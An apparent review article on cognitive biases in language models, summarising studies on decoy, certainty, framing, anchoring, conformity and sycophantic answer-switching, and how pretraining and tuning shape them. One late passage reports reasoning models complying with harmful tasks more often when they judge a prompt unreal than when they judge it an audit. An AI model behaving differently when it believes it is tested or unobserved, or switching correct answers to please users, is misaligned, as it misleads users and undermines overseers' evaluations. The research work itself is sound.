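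The decoy effect occurs when adding a third, clearly inferior option changes someone's choice between two others. In one example, the control prompt lists a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The treatment prompt adds a third phone that is worse than the $350 one but not clearly worse than the $130 one. Nobody has a reason to buy the third phone, but its presence makes people more likely to choose the $350 one.

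The certainty effect is an extra preference for a guaranteed outcome. The control prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. If *u* is the value a person places on a sum of money, and winning nothing has a value of zero, then

$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000) \iff 0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$$

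A cautious person can reasonably take the certain $3,000, but should then also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000 in the control. It is an error to choose the $3,000 option in one prompt and reject it in the other.

For belief bias, the researchers compared syllogisms about real things with syllogisms in nonsense words. The score is the increase in correct answers when believability points toward the right answer. These are the bias scores, where positive means the human direction:

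| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3 base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 (also preference-trained) | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
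| Flan-T5 (instruction-tuned) | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Fourteen of the 15 scores rose between each base model and the last tuned model in its family. Some of the rises in the decoy columns aren't increases in bias, since a score that moves from −0.15 to −0.02 is closer to zero. The tuned models' certainty and belief scores are mostly far higher, although the rise in T5's certainty score was not statistically significant.

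The evidence that tuning caused the increases is weaker for the GPT-3 models, because OpenAI didn't publish everything that changed between versions. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct allow cleaner comparisons. But the researchers scored the base models by the likelihood of each answer and the tuned models by their written answers. They report that a small check using likelihood scoring on the tuned models gave similar results.

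### A base model that ignores the question

The base models' low scores don't necessarily mean that they were unbiased. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that DaVinci almost always picked the last option in the decoy test. Because they used every order of the options, anyone can work out what a model that always did this would score. With two options in the control and three in the treatment, the target comes last half the time and then a third of the time:

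$$\text{decoy score} = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.17 \qquad \text{certainty score} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the two decoy tests and 0.00 on the certainty test. The position of the options alone could explain all three scores. So while DaVinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 shows a bias, DaVinci may not have been comparing the gambles at all.

The researchers tried to rule this out by first showing the models up to five examples of the format. The examples used unrelated choices, such as a white or a black shirt, to avoid hinting at the biased answer. The base models' scores stayed low, except that Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct had scored without examples. Mistral's base model therefore already had this bias, but the bias was only measurable once the prompt included examples.

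The remaining low scores are still ambiguous, because a model can copy the format of an answer without understanding the question. It would help to know how accurately each base model judged the nonsense syllogisms, where belief has no influence. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on syllogisms and belief bias rose together. GPT-4 was even more accurate, at 84%, but had lower belief scores than either tuned DaVinci model. A model may need some competence before it can show belief bias, and further competence may reduce that bias.

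### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines whether a tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on its instruction data. The study uses OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B, because both models and their tuning data are public. Flan, the tuning data for T5, covers more than a thousand language tasks, and each example pairs one instruction with one answer. Tulu-2, the tuning data for OLMo, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant.

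They tuned each base model on its own dataset and on the other model's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights being trained, for a total of 12 tuned models. They tested each model for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' set, and treated its 32 scores as one list, a "bias vector".

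These are some of the scores from the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
| Status quo | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |
| Framing | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |
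| Belief, valid arguments | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

Three copies of OLMo, tuned on identical data with different random seeds, had certainty scores from −0.15 to 0.16, though their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was always 45% or 46%. This spread in certainty scores is a problem for any comparison that uses one tuned model per base model, as *Instructed to Bias* did. The random seed could explain the rise in T5's certainty score from 0.09 to 0.17. It is less likely to explain Mistral's rise from 0.03 to 0.29, though nobody knows how much Mistral's score would vary between seeds.

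The researchers then compared two ways of sorting the tuned models into groups, by base model and by instruction data. They measured the quality of each grouping with the silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the other group, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A silhouette score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the groups aren't separated. The average score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. In a shuffling test, only grouping by base model was significantly better than chance.

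But a silhouette score of 0.104 is still weak clustering. The average distance between two bias vectors was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases, so sharing a base model brought them only about 11% closer. Sharing instruction data brought them about 4% closer. When the researchers scored individual scenarios separately, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant.

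The tuning was also lighter than that of the original Flan-T5. To save computing time, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5 had a belief score of 0.50 on valid arguments, while the three new versions averaged 0.10. Lighter tuning leaves more of the base model intact, which could make the instruction data look less important than it is. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned without this shortcut, so the result doesn't depend entirely on it. All of these models are small by current standards. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

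### How both results can be right

The two papers seem to conflict, since one blames tuning and the other blames pretraining. They measure different things. *Instructed to Bias* compares models before and after tuning, while *Planted in Pretraining* groups models that have all had some tuning. Suppose two base models both start at zero:

| | Before tuning | After dataset 1 | After dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
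| Base model A | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Base model B | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

Tuning causes every change in this table, yet the tuned models clearly group by base model and hardly at all by dataset. The belief scores on valid arguments show a similar pattern. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive scores, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

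Tuning doesn't always move these scores in the human direction. In the original, fully tuned OLMo, the certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 and the belief score on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32, while the score on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

So the base model strongly influenced which way tuning moved the score, but its own score did not predict that direction. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias", a disposition that pretraining creates and tuning reveals. Their experiment fits that explanation but does not measure the latent bias directly. To find out whether it exists, researchers have to elicit it from a base model or look for it inside the model.

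### Wrong hints in plain text and in chat

Two papers from 2026 tested this with multiple-choice questions and a misleading hint, such as a user who writes "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. Both measured how often models that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer with it.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and tuned versions of five models on seven kinds of hint. Llama 3.1 8B switched its answer on 11 questions before tuning and about 5,950 after it. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 showed the same pattern. OLMo-2 has public versions from each stage of training, and its switching rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning. The researchers concluded that tuning largely shapes susceptibility to hints.

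Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, with switches falling from 5,580 before tuning to about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. The "base" model may therefore already have learned from tuned models, though the comparison can't show whether this explains the result.

Three of the same researchers later found a problem with this kind of comparison. Both versions had received prompts in the chat format, whose markers for the user's and assistant's turns rarely appear in a base model's training data. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so hints had few correct answers to overturn. When both versions received plain text instead, the base models often followed the hints. Tuning significantly reduced switching to the hinted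 answer in four of the six models. In OLMo-2, tuning raised the switching rate from 33% to 43%, but the increase was significant under only one of two ways of reading the answers.

The format therefore reversed the conclusion for several models. When a tuned model follows hints in chat, its base version may follow them more often in plain text.

The researchers then looked for the least tuning that would produce the effect in chat. About 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a misleading hint, made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switch answers at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Using 200 examples about code had nearly the same effect. The code examples didn't teach the model that users are right about history or biology, so the tendency probably came from the base model. The lightly tuned versions were less accurate than the fully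 tuned one, answering about half the questions correctly without hints, compared with 73%.

Experiments on the models' internal components support the same conclusion. An attention head is a small component that carries information from one part of a prompt to another. In three models, restoring eight heads to the state they had without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switches, while restoring eight random heads undid at most 8%. The researchers also copied the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model. The tuned model's behaviour barely changed, although it should have stopped following hints if tuning had built the habit into those weights. The same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers, so this explanation may not extend to a judge that writes out an assessment.

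The size of the effect still depends on tuning. Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 share a base model, but a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model than in Tulu 3.

### Later stages of training

Tulu 3 and OLMo-2 have public versions from several points in their training, so researchers can test what each stage adds. After instruction tuning, the developers trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation, and then rewarded them for answers that a program could check. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that hints had a stronger effect after this last stage in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of those increases were significant. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, whose weights changed only 1/45 as much in the last stage as the smaller version's did.

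The rise is surprising because these rewards depended on whether answers passed a check, so a rater's preference for agreeable answers can't have caused it directly. To find the mechanism, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after the last stage. For hints like "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. The last stage therefore seems to change how strongly the model follows a tendency it already had.

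Training stages with the same name can have different effects, because developers use different data for them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a bias toward harmless options in the OLMo 3 family. The bias rose sharply at direct preference optimisation in the conversational models, but stayed near the base model's level throughout training in the reasoning models. The preference data for the conversational models ranked chat responses, whereas the data for the reasoning models contrasted strong and weak reasoning.

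In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) used repeated answers to separate the biases a model already has before tuning from those that tuning adds. They made requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted how often the model favoured one answer more than 65% of the time. They then repeated the requests in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a preference deep if the model usually still favoured the same answer, and shallow if it did not.

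| Olmo-3-7B after | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| The final stage | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Post-training nearly tripled the total, but almost all of the increase was in preferences that disappeared when the question changed. Repeating an answer isn't a cognitive bias, but a test with only one wording would count both kinds of preference as a bias that tuning had strengthened.

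Training in reasoning may reduce some biases. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Conversational models were more sensitive to both changes than people were. Reasoning models were almost unaffected by the order and much less sensitive to whether the outcomes were gains or losses. The same difference appeared between conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo-3-7B, and the researchers attribute it mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Other parts of the training seemed to matter little.

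However, all the gambles came from three basic pairs, and calculating expected payoffs is close to what mathematical training teaches, so the benefit may not extend to other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that two reasoning models in Knipper and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models but showed no comparable gain on the other biases.

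### Larger and newer models

Developers also change a model's size, architecture and training text from one generation to the next, and these changes affect biases too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models released in 2023 or 2024. They came from four families, each with a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one. The models answered 16 questions 100 times each, and the researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither.

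Six questions tested preferences. In one, a person who has been given $1,000 chooses between getting another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of getting another $1,000. A person who has been given $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. The other ten questions tested beliefs, for example by checking whether a model neglects how common something is when it estimates a probability.

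| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | | Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (older) | 1 | | Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (smaller) | 3 | | Gemini 1.5 Flash (smaller) | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus (large, recent) | 4 | | Gemini 1.5 Pro (large, recent) | 10 |

Across the four families, newer models gave significantly more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Larger models also gave more rational answers about beliefs but fewer about preferences, where their increase in human-like answers was not significant.

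The standard for preferences is open to dispute. A model that gambled in both versions of the $1,000 and $2,000 problem would be consistent, but its answers would count as neither rational nor human-like, because the standard requires risk aversion. The improvement in beliefs also had limits. When the models predicted the next value of a random series from a chart, the large ones were nearly unbiased, while the small ones tended, like people, to expect recent values to persist. The large models made the same error when they predicted five steps ahead.

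Bini and colleagues suggest that preference training made the newer models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power improved their beliefs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise argues that preference training can pass on raters' biases, or even amplify them. But Bini and colleagues tested only models that had already gone through preference training, so they had no base models for comparison. They could test their explanation by giving the same six preference questions to public versions of Tulu 3 or OLMo from just before and just after preference training.

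## Recognised experiments and other explanations of a human-like answer

In Bini and colleagues' study, newer models gave more human-like answers than older ones to classic questions about risk. The answers alone can't show whether the newer models are more biased or have better learned the human answers to these questions, which psychologists have published many times.

### Five explanations of one answer

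Suppose a model reads that several people have picked the wrong line in Asch's task, and it picks the same line. At least five explanations are possible:

- **Susceptibility.** The model tends to follow majorities, in this task and in others.
- **Recall.** The model's training data contain the experiment and its result (contamination), and the model repeats the result.
- **Playing the subject.** The model recognises the kind of experiment and answers as it expects a participant to answer.
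- **Obeying a cue.** Something in the prompt, such as the word "conformity", works as an instruction to agree.
- **Sensible use of information.** The model can't judge the lines itself, so the other answers are the best evidence it has.

Researchers can separate some of these by naming the experiment in the prompt, or by replacing its familiar content with invented content:

| Explanation | If the prompt names the experiment | If the content is invented |
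|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | No change | No change |
| Recall | The effect may grow, because the name helps the model retrieve the result | The effect disappears |
| Playing the subject | The effect appears or grows | The effect survives if the model can still tell which experiment it is in |
| Obeying a cue | The effect appears | The effect survives as long as the cue is there |
| Sensible use of information | No change | The effect grows where the model knows less |

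Recall can also make a model look less biased than it is, because textbooks usually print the correct answer beside the human mistake. In the Linda problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) suggests that models may have learned to associate the name "Linda" with the right answer, and proposes changing the name to "Bob" in a worked example to test this. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 still made the human mistake on a version that Suri and colleagues wrote to avoid the training data, about a woman in a colourful coat reading in a café.

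### Five experiments, named and unnamed

In the August 2026 preprint *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose introduces PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments rewritten for language models. Bose varied whether the experiment was named and whether its content was familiar. In the named version, the standing instructions identify the task as, for example, a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The unnamed version presents the same task as a routine exercise. The familiar content is that of the textbook task. The invented content replaces lines with strings of symbols, real quantities with made-up commodities, and the disease with a logistics failure.

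Bose also varied a one-sentence personality, which was agreeable, disagreeable or absent. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions, each with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two other experiments that didn't work.

Three models took the conformity test, but only gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took the other four. These are its results with no personality sentence:

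| Measure | People | Unnamed, familiar | Unnamed, invented | Named, familiar | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a wrong majority | 37% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index (median) | 0.49 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Framing effect | 50 points | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points |
| Sunk-cost effect | 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals in the group task | – | 14.4% | 19.4% | 23.8% | 10.0% |

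Without the name, gpt-oss-120B never followed the five scripted peers. With the name, it followed them more than twice as often as Asch's students had followed their group. In some replies it gave the correct line, then switched to the group's answer and cited the consensus as the reason. This is evidence against sensible use of information, since the model didn't need the peers' help. Recall of the line task doesn't fully explain the effect either, because almost half of it remained when symbols replaced the lines.

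Naming the experiment had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, which conformed on less than 1% of trials in all four conditions. So none of the three models was susceptible to a unanimous majority when the task was easy and the experiment was not named. Bose suggests that some conformity in earlier studies may have been a response to the label. But Weng and colleagues asked hard questions, so the models they tested had more reason to use the peers' answers as evidence.

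Anchoring, by contrast, depended heavily on whether the quantity was familiar or invented, and hardly at all on the name. gpt-oss-120B gave its learned answer for familiar quantities and more or less repeated the anchor for invented ones. Repeating the anchor may be the rational use of the only number in the prompt, and no normative standard makes that answer wrong, because an invented commodity has no true price.

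The test lacks questions whose answers the model partly knows, the kind on which people usually anchor. Huang and colleagues' question about Norway's fjords is probably one, and their models did show anchoring. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models could resist anchors when confident, even if wrong, and remained susceptible when unsure, even if accurate. Researchers testing for anchoring therefore have to choose questions by the model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

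Half-known questions still need both informative and irrelevant anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) defines a measure that compares the two, where *AI* is an anchoring index calculated on logarithms:

$$S = AI_{\text{informative}} - AI_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

A model that used information sensibly would have an index near zero for irrelevant anchors and a higher one for informative anchors, so *S* would be positive. If the model followed every anchor, relevant or not, both indices would be high and *S* would be close to zero.

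gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when the prompt named it. Otherwise, the model almost always chose the certain option under both wordings. The effect was 62 points on the published scenario and 79 on the invented one, whereas recall of the published percentages should have made it larger on the published scenario. The model may have learned a more general script, that framing experiments produce a difference between gains and losses. But the comparison used only one scenario of each kind, so some other difference between the two could explain the larger effect.

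The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. If gpt-oss-120B simply acted out whichever experiment the prompt named, it should have shown this effect too, but it didn't. However, the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right choice easy to find.

In the last experiment, the model had to divide points between its own group and another, though the groups meant almost nothing. People tend to favour their own group. When the prompt named the experiment and used familiar groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time and showed modest favouritism in its remaining answers. Counting each refusal as an equal split would make that favouritism about a quarter smaller. Bose nearly missed the refusals, which were the main finding, because his program didn't recognise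 their curly apostrophes and first counted them as unreadable answers.

### The effect of one sentence

The agreeable personality was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". The disagreeable one was sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others. Neither mentions money, risk or the experiment, but they changed most of the results:

| Experiment | What the sentence did |
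|---|---|
| Conformity, named | Agreeable: gpt-oss-120B rose to 96.7% on lines and 85.8% on symbols. Disagreeable: conformity disappeared in all three models |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | Disagreeable: the index fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90 unnamed |
| Framing, named | Disagreeable: the effect reversed, to −32 points on familiar content and −46 on invented content |
| Sunk cost | No meaningful change |
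| Group task | Both personalities: refusals fell to between 0% and 4.4% |

A general tendency to go along with prompts can't explain all of this, because the same disagreeable sentence removed one effect, reversed another and barely changed a third. The reversed framing effect would make sense if the model had learned the expected result and was playing a character who defies expectations, but Bose didn't test that. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, adding the disagreeable sentence also made the model go from almost always choosing the certain option to choosing it about half the time, with either wording.

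In Llama 3.3 70B, the name and the agreeable sentence together produced 46.2% conformity on lines but only 3.8% on symbols. This looks like recall of Asch's experiment, since the effect almost vanished when symbols replaced the familiar lines. But the name alone produced 0.4% conformity, so the effect also depended on the personality sentence. That sentence, about valuing group harmony, is close to an instruction to agree, and Bose treats all the personality results as effects of these particular sentences rather than of agreeableness.

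One of the two failed experiments tested whether a favour from a peer makes the model more willing to grant a demanding request. The sentence completely outweighed the favour. The agreeable model always complied and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without the favour. In the other failed experiment, the model estimated how many others shared its preference. Bose used repeated answers from the same model as the "others", and these agree with each other far more than people do, so every estimate looked too low.

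### A name can be an instruction

The results don't show whether a model is playing the part of a subject or obeying a cue. The label "Asch conformity experiment" identifies a famous study, but it also contains the word "conformity", and a model told that it is a participant might reasonably conclude that the user wants it to conform. Bose proposes giving the wrong label, for example by calling the conformity task an anchoring study. A model that follows the label should stop conforming, while one that recognises the task might still conform. A researcher could also identify Asch's study without using the word "conformity", as "a 1956 experiment on the lengths of lines".

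Psychologists have a similar worry about people, who may guess an experiment's purpose from hints, called demand characteristics, and try to produce the expected result. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson, with a sample of more than 12,000, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the effects. If that holds generally, naming an experiment may matter much more for some models than for people.

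A user message that expresses a bias doesn't push every model toward that bias. Weerasekara and colleagues compared user messages that expressed the bias being tested with messages that expressed a different one. If such cues influenced models in the expected way, matching messages should have raised the bias score more than the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching messages lowered the average size of the bias by 0.020 and the others lowered it by 0.026, a difference well within chance. The other seven models showed no matching effect either.

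Leaving out the experiment's purpose can also distort the results. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini act as a shopper who sees a product at a randomly chosen price. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. These assumptions are reasonable for a real shop, but they meant that the conditions differed in more than price. A prompt that revealed the random pricing cut the average error in predicting people's purchases from 0.53 to 0.40. That prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert on customers, which may explain some of the improvement.

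### Framing effects nobody named

PsyAgentBench's four single-model results may not hold elsewhere, and the framing result clearly doesn't hold for every model. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both wordings. They never named the experiment. When the models saw only the scenario, these were the shares choosing the safe option:

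| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points |

Recall of the disease problem can't account for gaps this large, because that problem supplied only a quarter of the answers. It could contribute at most 25 points, even if the model reversed its choice every time. In every model but Gemini, at least 16 points must have come from the other three scenarios. But all four scenarios put 600 units at risk and included an option to save a third of them, so a model could have recognised the structure without the disease.

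These six models answered directly, whereas gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were much less sensitive to gains and losses. This may explain why gpt-oss-120B showed no framing effect without the name, but a fair test would run all seven models on the same scenarios.

Requests for advice that don't involve choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble are less like the textbook experiments. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) built new scenarios about treatments, investments, careers and consumer rights, and stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand report that this changed the kind of recommendation in about a third of matched sets across seven models. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common. The models are unlikely to have been recalling a published experiment,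 so these results are better evidence that they are susceptible to framing, though less strongly than the gaps in the table suggest.

It is debatable how much researchers must change a task before it counts as new. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a minor variation on a known task may itself be a form of contamination. Rewording can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to memory. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would save several people but kill one, and an equivalent version set in the sky. Most models answered the two versions inconsistently. They may have recalled the usual answer to the original or been sensitive to wording in general. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to test several rewordings of each version. Recall is a good explanation only if answers differ more between the two versions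 than between rewordings of the same version.

### What models know about the tests

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four psychological questionnaires. The models identified almost perfectly which trait or value a question measured. When they had to choose answers to reach a target score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points per question, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. A model like this could easily give the answers a researcher expects from a subject.

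The evidence that models had memorised the questions is weaker. When models were asked to reproduce a question from the questionnaire's name and the question's number, their answers were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did better, and could fill in a missing keyword 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. A model can match a question about being talkative to extraversion by understanding the words, without having memorised the question. These tests used questionnaires, so they don't show how familiar models are with the experiments on bias.

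Recognising a study doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more human-like. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about commonsense reasoning. They also asked models to name the original paper from its materials. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in five. For Gemini, the correlation between how close its title was to the real one and how well its answers matched people's was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

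That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because with this number of experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.26. A model can also learn a famous effect without learning the title of any paper about it, and few of these experiments are as famous as Asch's.

Recognising that a situation is a test can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't know which test it is. Bose cites research in which reasoning models refused more requests when they judged the situation to be an audit, and complied more when they judged it to be hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal. Models that give electric shocks in a copy of Milgram's experiment may therefore do so partly because it is obviously staged.

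### Experiments that look like ordinary grading

A judge experiment can avoid much of this uncertainty by using real submissions, the organisation's existing rubric, and an irrelevant detail that could plausibly appear in the prompt, such as Kapetanovic and colleagues' prior scores. Such a prompt does not name a psychology experiment, and no textbook gives the "human" mark for that particular answer. A shift in the mark is therefore unlikely to come from recall or from the model playing the subject.

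Even if researchers replace the original task, a human-like answer could still mean that the model is susceptible to the bias, is obeying a cue, or is using the information sensibly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the source and relevance of the detail that may have influenced the answer. They also lose the original task's human baseline.

Researchers can check for recognition by showing the judge's prompt to the same model and asking what it might be testing. They should do this in a separate conversation, because asking the judge before it grades could reveal the study's purpose. But comparing the prompts that the model recognises with those it doesn't could mislead, because an extreme prior score is both easier to notice and a stronger anchor. A safer test is to choose half the submissions at random and tell the judge, in both their control and treatment prompts,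 that the study is about anchoring. Suppose the prior score lowers marks by 0.4 points without that sentence and by 0.1 with it. The judge's behaviour then depends on being told about the study, and the 0.4 is the figure that matters for ordinary grading, where the prompt doesn't mention anchoring.

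## Whether a psychology test predicts how a model judges

Suppose a model shows strong anchoring in a vignette, a short invented scenario like Malberg and colleagues' management decisions. A company might conclude that the model would also be swayed by earlier scores when it grades answers. Whether that is right depends on the test's predictive validity, meaning how well a score on one test forecasts behaviour in another setting. The company's inference needs three premises:

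- The score is stable, so another wording of the same test would give a similar result.
- The score reflects a disposition that the model carries from one task to another.
- Grading triggers that disposition.

### Whether the score survives rewording

Arbitrary features of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that GPT may judge whichever set is labeled "Set B" to be closer to "Set A" in 80% or more of cases, only because of how the prompt is arranged. The paper argues that no prompt is neutral, which calls into question any evaluation based on a single prompt.

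Oh and Demberg cite survey research in which typos and randomly altered letters significantly changed models' answers, although people are known to be robust to them. A vignette test therefore needs a second control, such as a version with a typo. If the typo changes the answers as much as the anchor does, the test is poor evidence of anchoring.

Changing a prompt's level of detail could also alter which bias looks like a model's main weakness. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, added detail improved resistance to availability bias (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) by up to 14.9%, but reduced resistance to overattribution by up to 8.8%.

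Sampling more answers to one wording doesn't solve this problem or make up for having too few items. A ranking of models becomes unreliable when a wording affects some models' scores more than others. If rewording moved every score by the same amount, a researcher could still rank the models correctly.

### Whether the disposition carries over

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two versions of a task that calls for Bayes' rule, then had them rate the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had given the same kind of answer. Over more than 5,000 trials, the models reasoned about as well as people, but they condemned the person for a judgment they had made themselves, and did so more than people do.

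Someone who tested only the models' own reasoning would have expected them to approve of the answer. The gap may arise because the models apply a norm of fairness when they rate a person but not when they solve the problem. An LLM judge usually rates the answer rather than its author's morals, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary grading. The experiment covered only two models, so it can't show whether models that are more biased in their own reasoning are also more biased as judges.

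Research on social bias has found similar gaps. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still have implicit biases. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) describes an earlier study in which models favoured résumés with female-associated names when comparing two candidates, but treated men and women almost equally when rating résumés one at a time.

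In Rozado's own experiment, most models chose women slightly more often for benefits such as promotions and loans, but chose men and women about equally often for layoffs and evictions. These results are only an analogy for anchoring or framing, but they show that the same cue can affect one kind of decision and not a closely related one.

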